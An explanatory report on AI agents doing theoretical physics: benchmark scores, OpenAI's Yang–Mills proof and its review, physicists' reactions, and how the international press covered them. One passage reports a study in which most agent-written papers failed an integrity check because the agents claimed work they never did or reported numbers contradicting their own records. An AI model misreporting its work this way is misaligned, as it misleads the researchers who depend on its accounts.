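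Each agent, a model with programming and calculation tools, tried every problem once with web search and once without. It received no hints beyond the prompt.

| Agent | Solved with web search | Solved without | Cost with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 | $116 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | $240 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | $95 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | $37 |
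| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | $180 for both attempts |

Astra cost about $2.37 per correct answer, which Raju compared to the price of a coffee in Paris. It scored about the same with or without web search, even though many of the problems need detailed formulas from the literature, so it had probably memorised much of that literature.

The score of 49 came as a surprise. In September Raju told a colloquium that the leading models could solve about 60 per cent of the problems, and when the set was complete, Astra appeared to solve nearly 90 per cent. The team gave Astra the human solutions to the rest and asked it to find its mistakes. Astra replied that the mistakes were in the human solutions. Raju told Kenneth Chang of the New York Times that the experts then repeatedly found small errors in their own calculations. The economist Alex Tabarrok called this the most remarkable part of the story (Tabarrok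 (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*). If "nearly 90 per cent" means about 44 problems, about five of the 50 human answers were wrong, a high rate for specialists working on problems they had chosen.

The corrections do not seem to have favoured Astra unfairly, since the answers are numbers that nobody could guess and Astra could hardly have matched the corrected ones by luck. A more serious concern is that answers may have leaked to the companies, because some contributors had used AI tools to solve their problems. Chandra and colleagues cannot rule this out. Luck also affects the ranking, because each agent had only one attempt per problem. An agent with a 95 per cent chance of solving each problem would usually score between 46 and 49, so Astra may not be better than Opus. Both are clearly better than the other three.

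With web search, Astra failed only one problem, which no other agent solved either. The problem shows a curve and asks for an equation that would produce it, and the solution involves some play on the wording.

Raju slept badly for a couple of nights after the result, from a mix of astonishment, excitement and fear. He told Kagan-Kans that there would be no second version, because "we've kind of hit the ceiling of well-defined calculations that people can do". A separate audit supports him. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Sous (2026) had experts recheck answers marked wrong on six older physics tests, and most of the errors were in the tests. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, one of the six, the corrected score of OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 47.3 to 78.7 per cent. Part of that rise may come from the experts also dropping some flawed questions.

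### What comes before the calculation

TheoPhysEval tests a late stage of research. Chandra and colleagues point out that somebody first has to construct a theory, ask a good question about it and turn the question into a calculation. If the calculation proves too hard, a good researcher looks for an easier one that is just as interesting, and in the team's experience current agents are not good at this. When the team asked agents to invent problems, the agents focused on details that people might find dull. Chandra and colleagues describe this as a lack of "taste" but admit that they could not quantify it and that other researchers may have had different experiences.

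The essay *Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026) gives examples of what taste can achieve. In 1983 Robert Laughlin wanted to explain the fractional quantum Hall effect, a strange behaviour of electrons in a strong magnetic field. No computer could have handled so many interacting electrons directly, so he guessed a formula for their joint quantum state that had the right symmetry and limiting behaviour. He won a Nobel Prize for it. Kenneth Wilson, who also put Yang–Mills theory on a lattice, worked with Michael Fisher on phase transitions in three dimensions. They solved the problem in 4 − ε dimensions, where it is manageable for small ε, and then set ε equal to 1. An agent that does well on TheoPhysEval could probably carry out such an expansion on request, but the test does not measure whether it would think of trying one.

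Agents did very badly when they had to do more of the research themselves. Welleck (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, gave nine agents a scientific paper and a direction for further work, and asked each for 15 follow-up papers in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions set by scientists at American national laboratories, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the agent claimed work it had never done or reported numbers that contradicted its own records.

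The two tests differ in subject and strictness, so the 98 per cent and zero figures are not directly comparable. Failures of integrity are also a different fault from poor taste. A physicist can catch an invented result quickly if there is a known number to compare it with or a proof to run through Lean. Otherwise, the physicist has to check everything the agent did, which takes up much of the time it saved.

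### Working with agents

Well-known theorists were already using AI models. Edward Witten has credited Claude Opus in recent papers, though Kagan-Kans does not connect any of them with the Yang–Mills proof. Juan Maldacena, who proposed that a theory of gravity can be equivalent to a theory without gravity on its boundary, acknowledged help from OpenAI's models in two papers in 2026. He uses the models for calculations and literature searches. The Turkish physicist Emre Onur Kahya reported in October that Claude Opus 5.5 had reproduced the core of his doctoral thesis in ten hours. The original had taken him a year and 500 pages of calculation by hand.

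Karch keeps agents running around the clock. He had written one of the faulty answers in Raju's set, and he now gives Astra one of his old papers every day to check for mistakes. "Pretty much every paper that I send it, it has something to say," he said. Ren reasonably cautions that a model asked to find faults will always find some, so Karch's remark is weaker evidence than the errors in Raju's set, which the experts themselves confirmed.

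During an interview in October, Matthew Schwartz of Harvard counted 20 sessions open on his computer, each on a different problem and each with 10 to 20 agents, or 200 to 400 agents in total.

Karch and Schwartz do not pay for all of this. OpenAI gives Karch an expensive ChatGPT subscription for free because it likes to see physicists using its models. According to Guokr, Anthropic asked Schwartz what he would do with more computing time, and gave him some when he said he didn't know and would have to try. Such gifts could make people more enthusiastic, though Karch still made the rudest comment on OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof. They also give the recipients a view of AI that colleagues with ordinary accounts do not share.

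Igor Klebanov, one of the five committee members, also spoke to Chang. His remarks were about his students at Princeton and AI in general, not the proof he had checked. He said he had not worked with AI for very long himself, but that his students talked to it day and night and were too excited to sleep properly. Michael Brenner of Harvard, who also leads research on AI for science at Google, told Chang that he wished he were a graduate student now.

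### Papers, secrecy and students

From January to October 2026, the arXiv's section for theoretical high-energy physics received about 30 per cent more papers than in the same months of 2025. In the previous 20 years, it had never grown by more than 8 per cent in a year. The figures do not show which papers involved AI, but no other explanation is apparent. Schwartz thought many of the new papers were badly written but the science in them was probably quite solid. Nobody can be sure, because nobody can read them all. Scott Aaronson, the computer scientist who had written about OpenAI's October papers, compared the new papers to an endless buffet, where a person can eat only so much even if every dish is excellent.

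Physicists have also become more secretive. Karch said that people who think they have a big idea keep quiet about it, because anyone who hears it can set an agent to work on it straight away. Janna Levin, an astrophysicist at Barnard College in New York, told Chang very little about her current research for the same reason. She wants to finish it soon and have it dated, so that people will know she did it before AI could have. In September, a rumour was similarly enough to start OpenAI's effort on Navier–Stokes, though the competitor Levin fears could be anyone with an AI subscription.

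Several of the physicists worried most about students. Young theorists used to build a reputation and a feel for the subject by doing long calculations. Karch believes that people who do enough mechanical problems eventually understand the concepts behind them, and he does not see how students could skip that stage. According to Guokr, Raju has stopped taking new doctoral students for now because he first wants to see what they would face. He is only one supervisor, though, and neither Kagan-Kans nor Guokr gives figures for other departments.

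Chandra and colleagues think supervisors may keep assigning students problems that AI can solve, as long as everyone understands that the purpose is practice. Students used to get both practice and a publishable original result from such problems, but AI can now produce the result for three dollars. Some students earn $80 to $100 an hour writing problems for companies that train AI. Karch considers this good pocket money but not a career, because it comes without health insurance.

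Chandra and colleagues also worry about fairness. Theoretical physics has been cheap compared with experiment, so a talented person at a poor university could compete. Work on the 50 problems cost little, but the team expects harder ones to need much more computing. The field is already less equal than it was, because one professor has several hundred agents, partly as a gift.

Professional bodies had started to respond to AI before the Yang–Mills announcement. At Gross's institute in Santa Barbara, physicists discussed the effect of AI on research and education in December 2025 and published a *Discussion summary* (2026) that other departments could use as a starting point. Quanta Magazine's *In an Age of AI, a Physicist Seeks What Endures* (2026) reported in September that Sarah Demers of Yale was leading the American Physical Society's work on a policy statement about AI. Such a statement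 could give supervisors some guidance on training. Gross's committee wanted a professional society to discuss a separate matter, the rules on releasing AI proofs.

### Why physics might not follow mathematics

Aaronson told Kagan-Kans that AI mastered mathematics and programming first because both have built-in checks, which companies need to train their models. Three days after the interviews appeared, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. A computer could check every line of that proof, but physics has no comparable check for its theories.

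Chang's article reached Brazilian readers as Estadão's *Físicos correm contra a IA para resolver mistérios do Universo*. In it, Marcela Carena, who directs the Perimeter Institute for Theoretical Physics in Canada, made the usual argument that a theory can be perfectly consistent and still not describe nature. Physicists therefore need telescopes and accelerators to find out which theories are true, however well a model can reason. Carena was talking about AI in physics generally. The SU(5) theory of Georgi and Glashow, which predicts that protons decay, illustrates her point. In the 1980s physicists watched thousands of tonnes of water for years without seeing a proton decay. This ruled out the simplest version of the theory, and a proof that it exists mathematically would not change that.

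Carena is right that AI cannot finish physics without experiments, but this is less reassuring for theorists than it seems. Human theorists can't confirm a theory by thought alone either. If AI proposed the theories and experimenters tested them, physics would still depend on experiment but might have little need for human theorists. Carena's argument is therefore a better reason to keep building detectors than to keep training people to calculate.

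Daniel Harlow said that most of the work in quantum gravity is figuring out what to do, and that he may have done 95 per cent of it by the time he can start calculating. An agent that does the remaining 5 per cent for three dollars saves him little. Yang–Mills was the opposite case because it had a written standard of success.

Quantum gravity also lacks experiments. To observe the quantum effects of gravity directly, physicists would need an accelerator with about 10¹⁵ times the energy of the Large Hadron Collider. With magnets of the same strength, the radius of the ring grows in proportion to the energy, so the radius would have to increase from 4.3 kilometres to 4.3 × 10¹⁵ kilometres, or about 450 light years. Karch said the field had plenty of ideas but was short of experiments. Ren fears that AI will worsen this imbalance by producing dozens of consistent and elegant theories that nobody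 can tell apart.

On the day the interviews appeared, Anthropic announced that Claude had answered two clearly stated questions about gravity. In 1983 Stephen Hawking and Don Page had found that a certain theoretical universe full of hot gas abruptly changes into one with a black hole at a critical temperature. Physicists can study the same change in an equivalent theory without gravity, but they did not know whether it was abrupt or gradual there. By 2003 they knew which calculation would decide this, but nobody finished it for more than 20 years. Copies of Claude did each step independently, compared their results and found that the change is abrupt. The other answer is an exact upper limit on the mass of the lightest black hole in a simplified universe with two dimensions of space. Lean checked the proof. Anthropic acknowledged that neither result directly describes our universe.

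The boundary therefore lies within physics. In *Physics Is Different*, Smidt (2026) emphasises how much standards of evidence vary between parts of physics, and expects machine learning to enter those parts unevenly. Where an experiment takes an afternoon, researchers can test a model's suggestions almost as quickly as Lean checks a proof. Quantum gravity is at the other extreme because it has no experiment and no agreed question.

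### Those who expect AI to go further

Some physicists Aaronson knows estimate that physics is only six to twelve months behind mathematics. Schwartz expects AI to carry out most of the creative steps by the summer of 2027 and to write papers from beginning to end without help. A year after that, he said, people will no longer understand what it is doing. Chua (2026) reported in *Is ‘vibe physics’ the future?* that Schwartz had already told young physicists at a conference in March that "AI will keep getting better and better at physics. We will not."

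Schwartz's forecast can be tested because it gives a date, and recent progress gives it some support. A leading model failed Raju's trial problem in the spring, and by October Astra could solve 49 out of 50 such specialist calculations. Still, Schwartz is extending a trend in calculations to the choice of what to calculate. Companies have no automatic check to train on for that choice, and the evidence so far consists mostly of physicists' impressions.

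4gravitons' *The Timeline for Replacing Theorists Is Not Technological* (February 2026) gives a reason for slower change that does not depend on what models can do. Companies and rich enthusiasts will aim AI at the questions they have heard of, so it will advance quickly in some specialties and hardly at all in others. OpenAI's choice of a famous prize problem fits this prediction well.

On 25 November, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford who also works on OpenAI's reasoning team, posted a paper proposing a quantum theory of gravity in four dimensions, a first test of AI in that field. The paper was unrelated to the files that Gross's committee released the same day. *GPT-6 Astra Helped Write a Quantum Gravity Theory* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the paper is 83 pages long and that Chandrasekaran worked out several calculations and proofs with Astra over some months, using about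 400 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Executives at OpenAI congratulated him on X. According to Ren, physicists who went through the paper objected that it assumes or postpones the hardest steps, including finding a physically reasonable quantum state and proving that the theory has the symmetry of general relativity. Gross's committee had needed two weeks to agree on the Yang–Mills theorem, even with a written standard and a computer-checked proof. Chandrasekaran's readers have neither and will probably argue for much longer.

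Many physicists would be glad to give up calculating. Harlow said he was not sad that the old way of doing physics was ending, and Jim Halverson of Northeastern University, who advises an AI start-up called Physical Superintelligence, told Chang he hoped physicists could use AI to build "intellectual skyscrapers". Raju thinks people may finally have time to think while AI does the calculations. He expects this division of labour to last at least a few months and does not know what will follow.

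Kagan-Kans's physicists also considered whether they would accept a theory of quantum gravity from AI if it meant the end of physics done by people. Schwartz would, though he joked that it was like selling his soul to the devil. Maldacena does not mind who creates the knowledge as long as people can still understand it. Harlow would refuse, and said he probably wouldn't look at the answer and would find a bar where he could play the piano.

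## How the press in different countries told the story, October to early December

Many of the articles about OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof were second-hand, based on OpenAI's announcement, the committee's statements or other journalists' interviews. Readers can judge how careful these articles were by whether they reported that OpenAI's model had solved only half of the prize problem, that outsiders could not read the proof for the first two weeks, and that the committee had not assessed the larger claims about QCD and the Standard Model.

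### October: reporting on a proof nobody could read

On 10 October, before OpenAI had announced any result in physics, the Chinese portal Sina republished a long essay called "Has AI conquered mathematics, and is physics next?" According to its summary, machines can write ever longer proofs but cannot tell people what a proof has shown or whether the evidence is good enough. Gross's committee faced the same difficulty a month later, when it found that OpenAI's first formal theorem was too weak. The essay was about fluid equations and the October manuscripts, so the many later headlines with the question "Is physics next?" were not simply reactions to Yang–Mills.

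The first reports after the 26 October announcement had little information beyond OpenAI's own post. Gizmodo's headline described OpenAI as trumpeting three more results, and Pearl's article was openly suspicious. The Russian magazine TechInsider chose a friendlier headline about AI's discoveries and how OpenAI works with scientists. In the article's summary, Vladimir Gubailovsky described the physics result as a rigorous proof that quantum chromodynamics exists.

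That follows OpenAI's heading, which named QCD rather than Yang–Mills. The choice was still unlucky, because the committee later accepted only the part without quarks, which KITP called a subproblem. In November, anyone who remembered the summary could easily have thought the committee had confirmed the theory of real protons.

### Yang's regret

On the afternoon of 27 October, DoNews carried a column headed "Has OpenAI made good Chen-Ning Yang's old regret?" It relies on a March 2019 conversation with Yang, who died a year before the column appeared, and quotes no physicist on the new proof. In the conversation Yang, then 96, looked back on his 1954 paper with Mills. Their theory required particles with charge but no mass, which nobody had ever seen. For that reason, Wolfgang Pauli had decided not to publish similar equations he had found. Yang said he and Mills published anyway because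 the theory was "very very beautiful" and because field theory still had no exact mathematical description, so it might one day overcome the difficulty.

"Regret" is the columnist's word; in the conversation, Yang treated the missing mathematics as a reason for hope. He and Mills had been troubled by the mass instead, which the columnist deals with too quickly. The columnist explains that massless particles cannot carry a force as short-ranged as the strong one, then writes that the Higgs mechanism solved the problem in the 1960s, but that is true only of the weak force. Gluons have no mass even in today's theory, so for the strong force Pauli's objection leads to the mass gap, the half of the prize problem that OpenAI did not solve.

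The column also says that quantum field theory's predictions match accelerator measurements to ten decimal places. Quantum electrodynamics reaches that kind of precision, but in measurements on single trapped electrons, not in accelerators, and the prize problem excludes electromagnetism. Calculations of the strong force are far less precise, and agreement to within about one per cent is usually a good result.

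On the three facts, though, the column was one of the best early reports. The columnist states both parts of the prize problem, including the requirement that the proof cover every compact simple gauge group, and points out that physics was the only one of the three discoveries for which OpenAI had published no material. The column ends by saying that "only half" is a polite way of putting it, since nobody had verified the conclusions or even seen them published. But halfway through, the columnist writes that OpenAI had indeed made up for Yang's regret, and a reader who stopped there would have come away with a different impression.

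DoNews also gives OpenAI's dates, which most other reports reduced to months or left out. The model produced its proof for pure Yang–Mills theory on 9 September, the day after the Navier–Stokes announcement, and its proof for QCD on 18 September. The Lean version, which covers only the pure Yang–Mills proof, was ready on 16 October. If the model started on 1 September, when OpenAI began its effort on the Millennium problems, it needed about eight days for the first proof. Translating that proof into Lean took up to 37 more days, compared with 17 hours for Navier–Stokes. The dates come from OpenAI, and nobody outside the company can confirm them. Still, readers could already see from them in October that the Yang–Mills and QCD claims did not have the same support, since only the first had a finished computer check.

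Editors look for a name their readers know. In China that name was Yang. The South Korean daily Segye Ilbo did something similar in September, when 25 Fields medallists warned about AI companies' race to solve open problems. *AI 수학풀이, 인류 지적활동 위협* ("AI maths-solving a threat to humanity's intellectual activity"; 고, 2026) first names the signatory June Huh, a Korean-American mathematician at Princeton, and then Terence Tao. The newspaper took the story from the French news agency AFP. Its choice of name is ordinary newspaper practice and doesn't show what Koreans think about AI.

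Two specialists writing for their own readers published headlines that went further than the evidence allowed, in opposite directions. Schiller's headline was about destroying AI's credibility, while 4gravitons published one beginning "Yang-Mills Exists" four days before the committee's verdict. Neither writer had been able to read the proof.

### Two Russian reports on the same afternoon

The committee published its verdict on 10 November, and two Russian technology sites reported it on the afternoon of 12 November. Computerra ran the headline "Experts have confirmed OpenAI's proof on Yang–Mills theory", followed by a mention of the million-dollar prize. Antipov's headline on SecurityLab, a computer security site, was "OpenAI's neural network has stumped physicists", with a second sentence about a machine getting closer to solving a million-dollar problem. Read alone, the headlines gave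 opposite impressions of whether the experts had succeeded.

Computerra's headline is closer to what happened. "Stumped" refers to the committee members' admission that they did not fully understand the proof, though they still reached a verdict. The mention of the prize could still mislead readers into thinking that OpenAI had won it, but the summary under the headline says that the second part of the problem remains unsolved.

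Apart from its headline, Antipov's article is the more useful of the two for learning what the committee had established. It covers all three facts, including that OpenAI's claim about QCD still needs separate study, and explains the limits of a Lean check. Antipov does not appear to have interviewed anyone, but the article links to the committee's files, OpenAI's announcement, the Clay Institute and Scientific American's account of the verdict.

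Nineteen days later Antipov published a long explainer on the same site under the sober headline "Yang–Mills theory in plain words: what OpenAI proved". Since one author's headlines on one site can differ this much, a headline is poor evidence of a country's mood.

In France, Numerama focused mainly on secrecy. Two of Lausson's headlines in the first half of November called the proof secret. The second, published at the time of the release, 15 days after the announcement, also mentioned weeks of frustration among mathematicians.

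### How long physics can hold out

By the end of November, newspapers and magazines mentioned the theorem only briefly, in general articles about AI and physics. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November had given editors a much bigger mathematics story, and they asked what would follow it.

On 30 November the Chinese popular-science outlet Guokr published "AI has conquered mathematics. How long can physics hold out?" The article opens by describing mathematics as a fortress about to fall. It quotes Suvrat Raju, Andreas Karch, Matthew Schwartz, Daniel Harlow and Scott Aaronson at length, but Guokr did not interview them. It attributes Schwartz's remarks only to an interview with "the media", and the source, Kagan-Kans's article of 17 November, appears only in the last line.

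Guokr lists only that reference, but it must have used others, because its article also covers the Riemann proof and Venkatesa Chandrasekaran's 25 November paper on quantum gravity, both of which came out after Kagan-Kans's interviews. Guokr also changed the tone. Kagan-Kans's article had, under its headline, the statement that AI can now do the calculations and the question of what is left for theoretical physicists. Guokr's headline drops the restriction to calculations and describes the whole of physics as under siege.

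Guokr's coverage of Yang–Mills is accurate but brief. It calls the proof the closest thing so far to a major physics discovery by AI, explains that half of the prize problem is still open and reports that physicists were unimpressed. It does not mention that the committee held the proof back, but the proof for pure Yang–Mills theory was public by then, so this mattered little to readers who only wanted to know the current status. Its failure to mention OpenAI's larger claims matters more, because those had not yet been assessed.

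Ren's article of 4 December asks almost the same question in its headline, "AI has just 'conquered' mathematics. Will physicists be next?", but puts the military verb in quotation marks. Like Aaronson, Ren attributes AI's progress to built-in checks, which he calls referees. He considers Yang–Mills theory the part of physics most like mathematics. To show what happens in a field without a referee, he cites a German physicist's finding that the number of papers on unified field theories on the open repository Zenodo had grown more than 300-fold in two years.

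Ren gathered material from more places than Guokr did. He reports that the Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin thought OpenAI's October papers had almost flattened his field. He also describes an emergency meeting at the Royal Society in London in late October, where a theoretical physicist said it might be the end of mathematics as we know it.

The table sets out how four of these articles treat the three facts.

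| Date and source | Headline in translation | People quoted | Only half solved | Proof at first unseen | Wider claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 October, DoNews | Has OpenAI made good Chen-Ning Yang's old regret? | Yang, from 2019 | Yes | Yes | Listed, with a warning that nothing is verified |
| 12 November, Antipov | OpenAI's neural network has stumped physicists | Nobody directly | Yes | Yes | Still need separate study |
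| 30 November, Guokr | AI has conquered mathematics. How long can physics hold out? | Raju, Karch, Schwartz, Harlow, Aaronson | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| 4 December, Ren | AI has just "conquered" mathematics. Will physicists be next? | Harlow and others, several unnamed | Yes | Yes | Absent from the account of the theorem |

All four make clear that OpenAI solved only half of the problem. This is the easiest of the three facts to get right, because the official problem has two parts and OpenAI claimed only one. Ren leaves out OpenAI's wider claims, which makes one passage misleading. He writes that the committee released the written proof only on 25 November, and that some critics who looked through it became surer that the affair was a publicity show. But the specific objection that circulated that evening was about the missing Higgs field in OpenAI's completion of the Standard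 Model. Ren does not tell his readers about that claim, so they will take the criticism as a judgement on the Yang–Mills proof, which had passed the committee's tests two weeks earlier.

Neither Guokr's nor Ren's account mentions that the first version of the theorem was weak, which the committee had disclosed on 25 November. Ren writes that the committee confirmed that the code had passed the machine's check, which makes it sound as if the five physicists had only run the check. Numerama mentioned the weak theorem in a headline on 7 December.

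### One New York Times article, three headlines

Outlets in other countries ran the New York Times article on AI in physics under very different headlines. InoSMI, a Russian site that translates foreign journalism, published it on 1 December. Its web page title kept the original question of whether physics is next now that AI has turned mathematics upside down, but the site wrote its own headline above the text, "Field found where AI is powerless: only people can work there". In Brazil, Estadão presented the article as a story about physicists racing against AI to solve the mysteries of the universe.

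The text fits the Brazilian headline much better than InoSMI's. It opens with Janna Levin's race to finish her work and includes Astra's score on Raju's problems. InoSMI's headline seems to come from a passage about experiments. According to the translation, neither people nor the leading models can make a major breakthrough in physics by thinking alone, but the headline mentions this limit only for AI.

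The evidence does not support a specifically Russian explanation for the claim that AI is powerless. Two and a half weeks earlier, SecurityLab exaggerated in the opposite direction with a headline that AI had stumped the physicists. A simpler explanation is that both claims attract clicks.

On 30 November, the Greek site Newpost headlined its version "AI in physics: it solves complex problems, but experimental verification decides the result". This gives both sides and is close to the argument Marcela Carena makes in the New York Times. It is longer and duller than InoSMI's headline, but someone who reads nothing else will still get the right idea.

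InoSMI's translation, dated 1 December, also keeps the New York Times's statement that OpenAI featured the physicist Nathaniel Craig on its website "this month". That was correct when the Times printed it, but Craig's post appeared on 15 November, so the translation puts it in the wrong month.

### What copying did to the facts

Some errors arose when editors shortened other outlets' articles. On the evening of 30 November, the news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) republished Guokr's article below a list of key points, one of which was that the 1,147-page proof had passed its review. This wrongly implied that experts had read and approved all 1,147 pages. Guokr had correctly written that the committee reviewed the machine-checkable version.

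The key points above Ren's article contain a stranger error. Read literally, one of them means that OpenAI claims to have proved half of Yang–Mills existence, but no one has defined what it would mean for a quantum field theory to half exist. Ren's own text gets this right.

Aaronson, a computer scientist, told Kagan-Kans that some physicists he knows think physics is six to twelve months behind mathematics. Within three weeks, two outlets had stated this guess by a few people as fact. Guokr does so in a section heading, though the body of its article attributes it to physicists Aaronson knows, and Huxiu does so in its key points. Ren attributes the estimate to unnamed physicists and suggests that it may be too cautious for calculations alone.

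Aaronson's comparison of the flood of papers to an endless buffet also lost its attribution. Guokr quotes it under his name, but Ren's article makes it part of the narration. Karch's remark that no physicist cared about the theorem was also repeated without attribution. Someone who reads Kagan-Kans, Guokr and Ren will therefore meet the remark more than once and may take it for the view of several physicists.

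The same caution applies to counting articles. Guokr's article appeared on the news site ifeng at eight in the evening and on Huxiu nine minutes later, so a search for Chinese reactions finds the same text twice. It is based largely on one American journalist's interviews. Estadão and InoSMI add coverage from two more countries but no new interviews. Much of the later coverage relies on just two sets of interviews with physicists, one by Kagan-Kans and the other by the New York Times.

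Descriptions of Raju's test also became grander. The New York Times, in InoSMI's translation, describes the problems as harder than those in a graduate course but well short of the research frontier. Guokr describes every problem as a research result that a physicist had never published. Many were variations on published calculations, but a reader of Guokr might conclude that AI had already made 49 small discoveries.

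The reports that avoided such errors differed in style and nationality. DoNews used clocks, drums and vending machines to explain the subject to a general audience, while Antipov wrote for readers interested in computer security. Both separated OpenAI's claims from what others had confirmed, and said which theory each claim was about. Antipov also linked to the committee's own files, so readers who doubted the word "stumped" could check what the committee had approved.
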